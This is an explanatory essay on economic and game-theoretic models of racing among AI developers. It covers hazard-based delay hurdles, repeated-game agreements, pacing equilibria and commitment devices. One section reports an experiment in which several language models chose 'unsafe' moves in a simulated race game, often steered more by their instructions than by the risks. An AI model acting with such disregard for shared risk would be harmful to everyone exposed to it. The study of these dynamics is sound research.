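Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 12%, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys the business of all of them.

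An extra month of delay allows another month of safety research, which in the baseline cuts the hazard still ahead by about 8%. But it also exposes everyone to the existing models for another month. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard the value of a month, *V*. If *V* is 2%, one more month of delay by all the developers lowers the total hazard by 0.02.

A racing developer accepts a month's delay only if

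*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of developers | 3 |
| *r* | Discount rate, or how much value a payoff loses by coming a month later | 0.25% a month |
| *κ* | How much a head start helps: each month ahead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by *e*^*κ*, where *e* is now the number 2.718 | 0.075 |
| *π* | The share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

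With *κ* at 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds of winning by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two equally placed rivals therefore wins 55% of the time, so developers that are behind still have a decent chance.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose each of three developers has a business that will be worth 1 if nothing goes wrong, and the market leader will get an extra prize of 3. The industry's total value is then 6, and the prize is half of it. While the three are level, each expects a third of the prize, so each has a stake of 2.

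If one developer arrives a month before the others, its chance of winning rises by 0.075 × ⅓ × ⅔, or 1.67 percentage points. That is worth 0.05, or 2.5% of its stake, and receiving its payoff a month sooner adds another 0.25%. It therefore loses 2.75% in all if it delays by a month.

If one developer waits a month alone, the total hazard falls by only a third of *V*, because the other two developers' models still pose two thirds of the danger. All three businesses become safer by that amount, but the developer that waited counts only the benefit to its own business. It therefore waits only if *V*/3 is at least 2.75%, so *V* must be at least 8.25%, or about 8.3% with Gan's rounding.

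Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this hurdle. Another 0.50 points, (*N* − 1)*r*, arise because each developer ignores the harm to the others. The remaining 7.5 points, *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, come from the contest for the prize.

If a common rule binds all three developers to wait a month, the hazard falls by the whole of *V*. One of them still wins the prize, and their odds of winning don't change because they are still level. The only loss is from discounting, so the hurdle is *r*, or 0.25%. A racing developer therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month of delay as the three would demand together.

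| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the harm its own speed does to the others | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

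At 0.06% of compute, the common rule nearly halts capability research. The developers still arrive after 69 months because their compute doubles every six months. Few companies or governments would accept a delay of more than four years, so the paper's less drastic case, in which a common rule may add at most 12 months, is more useful for policy. The best rule within that limit puts 7.7% of compute into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. That is much lower than 75%, but the reduction is only about 40% as large as the reduction under the unlimited rule.

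The common rule maximises the developers' joint value. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the industry. A rule that a government chose for the public could therefore be looser or stricter.

### More rivals, lone restraint and required safety work

Adding a developer raises the hurdle because each developer then has one more rival to take the prize from and is responsible for a smaller share of the total danger. This comparison keeps the prize at three times the value of one business.

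| Developers | Hurdle | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. It is at least as natural to assume that each new developer adds its own hazard. Individual developers may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one developer to five.

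A single careful developer achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of compute, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. Most of the reduction comes from the careful developer's own AI models. The model implies that the risk would fall to about 61% even if the rivals didn't respond, so their slowdown lowers it by only about four more points.

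When one developer slows down, its rivals may speed up. In this model, they slow down in response to a small slowdown only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times as much as one business, where *N* is the number of developers. With three developers, the threshold is three businesses, which equals the baseline value, so rivals hardly react to a small change. With four, it is eight businesses. This somewhat supports the common objection that a developer that slows down alone mostly gives up its place in the race.

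A voluntary promise by all three developers to keep to the common pace has the same problem. At that pace, one more month of delay is worth 0.25%, but a developer acting alone would want it to be worth 8.3%, so each has a strong reason to go faster. Developers in the model choose their pace only once, so the model leaves out any restraint that comes from expecting rivals to respond to a breach.

Requiring more safety work lowers the risk, but developers use some of the added safety to go faster. Gan considers a case where every developer's safety share rises but each is still free to choose its speed.

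| Compute for safety | Compute for capability research when racing | Chance of catastrophe when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75%, the maximum | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Making safety research more productive has a similar effect. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing developers would speed up in response, so it would fall only to 66%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

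The offset is probably too large in this model, because developers earn nothing from serving customers. In the bottom row, safety and capability research use all the compute, leaving none for customers. A real company needs revenue from its customers, so it would find it harder to speed up.

### Publishing every finding at once

Gan also finds a way to reach the common pace without limiting speed. If every developer publishes each capability finding as soon as it makes it, they all work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. The ignored harm disappears too, because each developer's research now advances its rivals' models as much as its own. With three developers, each brings about a third of the industry's progress and a third of the added danger, and both affect everyone equally. Weighing a third of the progress against a third of the danger gives the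 same answer as weighing the totals, so each developer uses the common rule's hurdle of 0.25%.

Leaks discourage safety research in the same way, which is a loss, but slower research into dangerous capabilities may be what the industry wants.

Real open releases fall well short of this ideal. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which restores part of the race. A developer that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up that research. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the published findings too. It defines catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so it omits the danger that criminals or terrorists might use what developers publish.

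Full publication also needs an agreement of its own, because a developer that holds back one important finding while the others publish everything has a lead that nobody can match. A breach could be as hard to spot as a breach of a limit on development speed.

### How far to trust the numbers

The baseline inputs are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan assumes that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then sets *κ* to the value that makes this their best choice. The 7.5 points for the contest are therefore what is left of the 8.3% that a month of delay is worth at that speed, after subtracting 0.75 points for discounting and ignored harm.

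But the remainder could also be explained by developers thinking catastrophe is much less likely than the model assumes. In the model, they believe the chance is 75% and race anyway. If they believe it is much lower, a much smaller prize is enough to make them race. Below about 12%, discounting and ignored harm are enough to push capability research past half of all compute, even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. These are not forecasts for a race at full speed, for which the figure should be higher, but they are low enough to make the 75% baseline look extreme.

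The contest's share of the extra risk also depends on whether it is removed before or after the other cause, which is that developers don't count all the harm their speed does to others. The chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing, 69 percentage points higher than under a common rule. Removing the contest first closes 63 of those points, or 91% of the gap. If developers first have to count all the harm, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest after that closes only 39% of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the harm acts as if every gain from speed, including the gain from the contest, were three times as large.

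Gan reports an average of 65% over the two orders. Either remedy would help a great deal by itself. Holding developers responsible for the damage they do to one another would remove 42 of the 69 points, even with the prize still in place.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Part of the gap that closes if the contest goes before the ignored harm | 91% | 69% |
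| Part that closes if the contest goes afterwards | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

In this model, delay helps only because safety knowledge grows with time. Gan derives the rate of growth from another judgement in the same worked example, that a regime of outside risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Without this learning, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to dangerous models, and even under a common rule the best choice would be full speed. Someone who thinks safety research needs the newest models to make progress should therefore expect a slower pace to help much less. The baseline also no longer holds if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* then makes 50% the developers' best choice. With *κ* left at 0.075, they go at full speed instead.

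So the figures of 18 and 69 months describe one scenario and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The formula for the hurdle applies more widely, because it assumes only that there is a prize for arriving early, that all developers share the danger, and that each developer takes its own losses into account.

### Splitting the same resources among more firms

The newcomers in Gan's model bring their own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause disaster once it arrives. Fragmentation is therefore dangerous in both models, despite their different assumptions about resources. This agreement is only modest evidence, since both models assume a large reward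 for coming first.

In their model, a firm that achieves AGI can also expect to gain from it only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. This can be rational. Suppose that building AGI gives the winner 10 with a probability of 80%, and otherwise causes a disaster in which every firm loses 60. The winner can expect to lose 4. But if a rival is going to build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out can expect to lose 12, so it does better to race. A company head who warns of catastrophe while spending billions on AI may be in this position. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may support regulation because common limits ease the pressure to keep up.

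The same threshold complicates the case for limiting compute. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below the threshold, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety, but more dangerous when the number is above it. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with only two or three leading developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, though it would be hard to persuade a competition authority to accept this. The researchers also see merit in a public AI project that puts safety first, because it could make private rivals more careful.

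Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one developer slowing down first. In their model, rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to a safer pace, and all of them can end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down if the first developer slows down a lot, but not by much. A lone commitment may therefore be worth making, but the calculations so far don't support relying on it.

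### People and language models in the race

All these models assume that developers calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Domingos and Han had people play such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move of 1 step forward and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps.

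| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Player unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The table shows what a player earned in one round. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth and each later round it had a 20% chance of ending. The player in front then won 100, or both got 50 if they were level. A player who won or tied also risked a setback that would take away everything they had earned. The probability of this setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

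The results supported neither of the two predictions Domingos and Han had registered in advance. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices in the race.

The size of the prize may explain the first of these results. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also plays safe throughout ties and earns 59. Playing a single round unsafe puts the player half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, one unsafe round in nine carries only a 10% risk, so this is worth about 99 on average. According to the theory, races like this one, in which the slightest lead decides everything, are the most dangerous.

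In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 choices by 338 people, a player whose rival had just chosen unsafe had about 80% higher odds of doing the same, other things being equal. This was the most robust pattern in the data. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead went with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice, but this was barely significant, and it wasn't significant when first-round choices were excluded. When a player had just chosen unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead went with higher estimated odds of an unsafe choice. None of this shows cause and effect, since each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

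The setback in this game hits only the player who wins or ties, so the experiment tests the effect of wanting to win without any risk of harming others. A real race has both. People's tendency to copy an unsafe rival is a problem for a developer that hopes to skip safety work unnoticed, and it suggests that a common rule has to deal with the first breach quickly. But the players were strangers in a short game, while the heads of AI companies have boards, lawyers and years to think.

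*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared 60 runs of the same game by each of seven language models with 340 runs by the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

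The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The models also reacted differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 90%, Gemini-3-Flash's share of unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano closely matched the human average but didn't play like the people did. A clustering program found eleven patterns of play, which covered 87% of the runs. All eleven occurred among the people, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three.

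The models' instructions affected their choices more than the rules of the game did. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to take risks was almost unrelated to how they played. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Gan's main case predicts a steady rise as rivals are added, which neither model showed, but the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is a poor test of the prediction.

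Pham and colleagues also checked whether a language model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17%. Stronger models may well do better, but a model that picks the safe option has not necessarily weighed the risk. Simulated races between language models are therefore a weak guide to what companies will do. They are more informative about a company that lets AI agents make some of its decisions, because the wording of the agents' instructions could largely determine how hard that company races.

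## When restraint enforces itself over time

In most race models, including Gan's, each developer sets its pace once and its rivals cannot respond. Real developers deal with each other again every few months, whenever one of them releases a model or publishes, or fails to publish, test results. A developer that breaks an agreement today can expect to suffer for it later, and that prospect may lead it to comply even if no court would enforce the deal. Economists call such a deal a self-enforcing agreement.

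### The price of cheating

Suppose the two developers now play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed end. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each developer cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

Let *δ* be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. The round after that has weight *δ*², and so on. The weight is low if the developer is impatient, or if the relationship may soon end. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*δ* + 3*δ*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when

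*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = ½.

A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one will keep the agreement if it expects the other developer to do the same.

This assumes the other developer notices the breach at once. If it takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheater gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each later round, and the condition becomes *δ*^*k* ≥ ½.

| Rounds before the breach comes to light | Weight needed on the next round |
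|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

In other words, the breach has to come to light while a payoff is still worth at least half as much to the cheater as the same payoff when the cheating began. If a round is a month and *δ* is 0.97, the agreement survives a delay of up to 22 months. If *δ* is 0.9, it survives only six. A bigger payoff from cheating also shortens the time available. If cheating alone had a payoff of 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from half to three quarters, and a developer with a *δ* of 0.97 would cheat if it could hide the breach for ten months.

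### When the end is in sight

If both developers know which round is the last, neither has any future cooperation to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in that round whatever happens earlier, they also have no future cooperation to lose in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. A constant chance of stopping after each round avoids this, because no round is known to be the last and the chance only lowers *δ*. But in AI the chance may not be constant. If developers think the race is about to be decided, *δ* drops, and those who expect this have less to lose by defecting earlier.

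People don't reason backwards as thoroughly as this. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the payoffs and the number of rounds affect how much people cooperate at the start, although in theory nobody should cooperate at all. David Kreps and colleagues offered an explanation in 1982. If there is even a small chance that the other player always answers cooperation with cooperation, it can be rational to cooperate until the last few rounds.

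When people don't know which round will be the last, experience makes their cooperation depend more on the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled more than 157,000 choices by 2,415 people to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a typical game. Raising the chance of another round from about 10% to 90% increases estimated cooperation from 49% to 62% among beginners, and from 20% to 81% by their fifteenth game. AI developers are also playing their game for the first time, though they have more advice than the students in a laboratory.

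The survey also found that people often fail to cooperate when *δ* is only just high enough. One reason is that each side doubts the other will cooperate. If a developer thinks its rival is equally likely to follow the grim trigger or always defect, then with the payoffs above, cooperating is worth the risk only if *δ* is at least 0.6, instead of 0.5.

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, removed this doubt by having 100 students play against a program they knew would follow the grim trigger. The threshold was again one half. In the first round, 9.5% of students cooperated when the chance of another round was 0.1, and 76% when it was 0.7. Many then defected later in the game, apparently because they were trying to guess the last round. Students who did better on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to defect late, so better reasoners may not be safer partners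 when the end is near.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Repeated rounds are a crude picture of AI development, because a company keeps what it built in earlier rounds. The two-firm model by Fudenberg and Koh allows for this. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and immediately sees what the other does. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. The safety threshold, which can also stand for the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1.

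There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, the danger rises or stays level as the frontier moves further past it. Pausing doesn't remove the danger at once, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

At top speed, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate *β*. For example, suppose *α* is 30% a year and *β* is 20%, safety advances at half the top speed, and both firms discount the future by 20% a year. Each firm's profit then grows by 10% a year if both race, and by 5% if both keep exactly to the safety threshold.

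The risk of racing usually changes as the frontier rises further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. Earlier risks count for more because firms discount the future. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, the effective hazard equals it.

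A firm weighs the effective hazard of racing against the growth it would lose by pacing, which depends on what its rival does. If both pace, each loses (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) of growth, which is 5 points a year in the example. If the leader paces while its rival keeps racing, the leader loses (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15 points, because the rival's progress still reduces its profits. These two losses are the levels of effective hazard that separate three regimes.

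| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two | 5% to 15% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 15% | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

In the lowest-hazard regime, the threat to race does not deter firms from breaking the agreement. At a hazard of 3%, pacing together is worth 6.7 years of current profit to each firm and racing together is worth 7.7, so a firm that breaks the agreement is better off when the others respond by racing. At 8%, racing together is worth only 5.6 years of profit, so the threat works.

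The middle regime is a stag hunt, in which both firms would rather pace but neither wants to be the only one. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. Two firms that talk to each other could probably reach it too, provided both know they are in this regime.

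In the highest regime, a leader gains by holding back for a while even if its rival never does. But the model doesn't rule out every equilibrium with some racing.

### How the firms would pace

The pacing strategy is more forgiving than a grim trigger. Firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance only as fast as it rises. If they are already above the threshold, they pause until it catches up, or race if that would take too long. With the numbers above, they would wait up to 19 months at a constant hazard of 8% and up to four years at 20%.

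In this model, a firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader either waits for it or races somewhat further before waiting. The leader can wait because only the frontier creates danger, so a follower adds none by catching up, and once the firms are level they keep to a common pace. But if safety is too far behind, the leader races forever. Two firms that would have kept to a common pace if they had started early may therefore refuse to once the frontier is well ahead of safety.

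Faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the boundaries fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, so a constant hazard of 8% puts the firms in the highest regime instead of the middle one. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous, but under the model's assumptions this never outweighs the smaller loss of growth. Even safety progress close to the top speed doesn't always eliminate the racing equilibrium.

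Patience also helps, but only if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later years of a race. If the hazard is constant, patience does not affect the boundaries. Patience is decisive in the repeated dilemma but not here, because firms in this model see immediately when a rival speeds up, so a cheater never gets a round of undetected gain.

The firms could also use a grim trigger, pacing until one of them departs from the agreed path and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works for a wide range of profit functions, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary and pacing is always worth at least as much to each firm as racing. They also show that the firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example with an 8% hazard meets the conditions for this. The most profitable agreement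 the firms can enforce by themselves may therefore be more dangerous than pacing.

### Progress behind closed doors

Companies know about their own unreleased AI systems long before their rivals do. In a variant of the model, a new capability becomes public, and affects profits and risk, only after a fixed lag. Before its rival can react, a firm that secretly starts to race builds a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag. Unlike the cheater in the repeated dilemma, it keeps this lead after its rival starts to race too.

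The table applies the paper's formula to the same example, with a constant hazard above the threshold.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which joint pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | None |
| 6% | 8 months |
| 8% | 26 months |
| 10% | 49 months |
| 15% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy therefore does the most harm when pacing is only slightly better for the firms than racing. Above 15%, firms can pace without the threat of retaliation, so it doesn't matter how late they learn of a breach. Joint racing is also an equilibrium however long the lag, so openness can make restraint possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag.

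The table may be too generous because it assumes that an unreleased model is harmless and earns nothing. Developers already use their own models for research, and a secret model that speeds up its maker's work would widen the hidden lead faster than the formula allows.

A lag in seeing what rivals do also makes it harder to stop. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms cannot resume development once they stop, and the danger ends when all have stopped. If firms learn late that a rival has stopped, they play a war of attrition, in which each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. This pushes the frontier beyond the limit that applies when each firm immediately sees what its rival does.

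### How much the model can bear

The model's most important assumption is probably that a disaster matters to firms only as lost profit. In the example, joint pacing can't last at a hazard of 4% a year, even though that implies a one-in-three chance of disaster within ten years. A developer that expects a 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years faces a hazard of only about 1% a year. If racing adds more than 10% a year to profits, which is plausible for companies growing as fast as the leading AI developers, the hazard must be even higher before joint pacing can last. Self-interest alone may therefore fail to restrain developers at levels of danger that the public would find intolerable.

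In the model, the speed of safety progress, *g*, is fixed from outside, so firms can't fund safety research or free-ride on each other's spending. Slowing the frontier also doesn't slow safety research. But if researchers need the newest AI models to learn how to control them, pacing would lower *g*, which would make pacing harder to sustain. Governments could raise *g* with public money, which would both reduce the risk and strengthen the firms' reasons for restraint.

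With only two firms, each knows whom to punish if the agreement is broken. A third firm outside the agreement would do more damage than its size suggests, because this model assumes that the danger depends only on the frontier. Once the third firm takes the lead, the other two keep losing profit through restraint that no longer reduces the risk. Other race models assume that every developer adds to the danger. Restraint by two firms would then still reduce the risk somewhat, but a follower racing to catch up would add to it.

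The model also assumes that both firms know exactly where the threshold is, but real developers disagree about whether current AI systems are already above it. A developer that thinks the threshold is higher than its rival thinks it is could keep racing in good faith, and the rival would see a breach.

### A lead that ends the game

A victim can retaliate only if they are still able to hit back. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. The threat of later punishment can't protect either of them, however often they meet, because the one who is shot in the back would be dead and unable to retaliate.

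A less extreme version fits the repeated dilemma. Suppose a developer that cheats for one round has a probability *w* of gaining a permanent lead, which earns it 5 in every later round. Otherwise its rival recovers and both defect from then on. The agreement now holds only if *δ*(1 − *w*) ≥ ½. When *w* is 20%, the required *δ* rises from 0.5 to 0.625. When *w* reaches one half, no realistic amount of patience is enough.

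No lead is permanent in Fudenberg and Koh's main model, because a firm that is behind can always go on developing. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, firms compete to reach AGI first, and Gan's contest also has a prize for the winner. Whether repeated dealing can restrain AI developers therefore depends largely on whether a lead of a few months could become permanent. If it could, early detection is valuable for a second reason, because a cheater caught after one month has had less chance to gain a permanent lead than one caught after twelve.

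### Shifts in power

An agreement can also fail because one side is growing stronger, even if neither has cheated and both understand each other perfectly. Imagine two states that divide something worth 1 a year. Fighting would destroy 20% of it and give the rest to the winner. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning today and a 70% chance in a few years.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56 a year. If it waits, the rising state will later be able to insist on 0.56, which leaves the declining state with 0.44. A patient declining state therefore fights now, although peace would leave more to share. In Fearon's words, it fears "the peace it will have to accept". The rising state would promise to go on accepting a smaller share, but once it was strong it would have no reason to keep the promise.

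*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that, in general, a deal breaks down when power shifts between periods by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could by fighting. In an example with patient states, the deal breaks down when the rising state's chance of winning increases by more than 25 percentage points. Powell shows that the advantage of striking first can break a deal in the same way, because a state that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first.

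For governments, fighting could mean actual war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one of them develops superintelligence. For companies, the equivalent of fighting is to abandon the agreement and race while they still have a chance of winning. A developer whose rival is about to open much larger data centres may prefer to break the agreed pace this year because it expects the rival to break it next year from a stronger position. Slow, predictable changes in strength threaten an agreement much less than sudden ones.

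*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, describes a challenge to this account of war from Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They point out that a military build-up takes years to pay off. A stronger state that sees the build-up can deter it by threatening to strike before the weapons are ready. Power then never shifts, so the problem arises only when the build-up is at least partly hidden. AI developers would struggle to hide a data centre but could easily hide a better training method. The argument also relies on a threat of force, which governments can make but companies can't.

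Another solution Fearon mentions is for the rising side to give away some of its new strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A developer with a growing advantage in chips could likewise let the others use some of its chips, if it valued the agreement enough.

### Punishments that hurt the punisher

A grim trigger hurts the victim of a breach as well as the cheater, since both then earn 1 instead of 3. The cheater can propose that they forget the breach and go back to cooperating, and the victim would gain by agreeing. But if both know in advance that the victim will agree, the threat no longer deters cheating.

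Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, therefore looked for agreements that survive such offers. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if no part of it leaves both players worse off than another part would. The grim trigger fails this test because mutual defection is worse for both players than the cooperation they began with.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the solution is for the cheater to do penance by cooperating while its victim defects, after which both return to cooperation. The victim gets 5 during the penance, so it has no reason to cut it short. If *δ* is 0.7, one round of penance is enough, because cheating and then doing penance is worth 5 + 0 = 5 over two rounds, while honest play is worth 3 + 2.1 = 5.1. The cheater also has reason to accept the penance, which is worth an average of 2.1 a round, compared with 1 for refusing. Eric van Damme showed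 that, with suitable penances, cooperation can survive renegotiation at exactly the same values of *δ* as under the grim trigger. Farrell and Maskin's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) extends this result to other games. In most other games, however, including some standard models of competing firms, renegotiation rules out some cooperation.

Theorists disagree about how serious the problem is. According to *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, David Pearce argued in 1987 that players may not achieve the best cooperation because no punishment is both credible and severe enough, while Farrell and Maskin found that very patient players usually lose nothing.

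For AI developers, the threat to race forever after a breach looks weak, because in the example with an 8% hazard both firms would gain by pausing and then returning to the common pace, as long as safety could catch up within 19 months. The limits on secrecy in the table above depend on that threat, so they may again be too generous. A penance would be more believable, with the developer that had gone too fast stopping while the others drew level. This would benefit the others and, if only the frontier is dangerous, add no risk.

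Fines are another punishment that the victims have no reason to cancel. *Renegotiation Proof Relational Contracts* (2013) compares them with price wars in a cartel. A price war costs every member money, so the members are tempted to overlook a violation, whereas a fine benefits the members who receive it. But a company can refuse to pay a fine, just as it can refuse to stop developing. The others then need a punishment that works without its consent, and they must be willing to carry it out even if it leaves them worse off.

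## Making a promise believable

Developers have to decide whether to trust one another before an agreement begins, while punishment comes only after a breach. A promise of restraint is easy to doubt because the developer that makes it will have reasons to break it later. The American economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a kidnapper who loses his nerve. The kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim gladly promises not to, and both would gain if the kidnapper believed him, but once free, the victim would have no reason to keep his word. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to some shameful act. The kidnapper could expose it if the victim broke his promise, so the victim would have a reason to stay silent and the kidnapper could let him go.

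Economists call such a step a commitment device. In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a developer gains 2 by defecting against a rival that cooperates. Suppose it deposits 3 with an outsider, who keeps the money if the developer defects. Cooperating is then its best choice whatever the rival does. A deposit of 1 would be too small, because the developer would still get 4 by defecting against a cooperator and only 3 by cooperating.

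### What holds a company to its word

Companies rarely put down deposits that they would lose by breaking a promise, but breaking one can damage their reputations. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI gave as a reason that Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, including one with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX, so distrust may not have been its only motive.

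A good reputation can also bring rewards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he writes, almost always become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this effect but suggests that some candidates may praise the practice because they want the job, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. Reputation also protects a promise only if outsiders can see whether the company keeps it.

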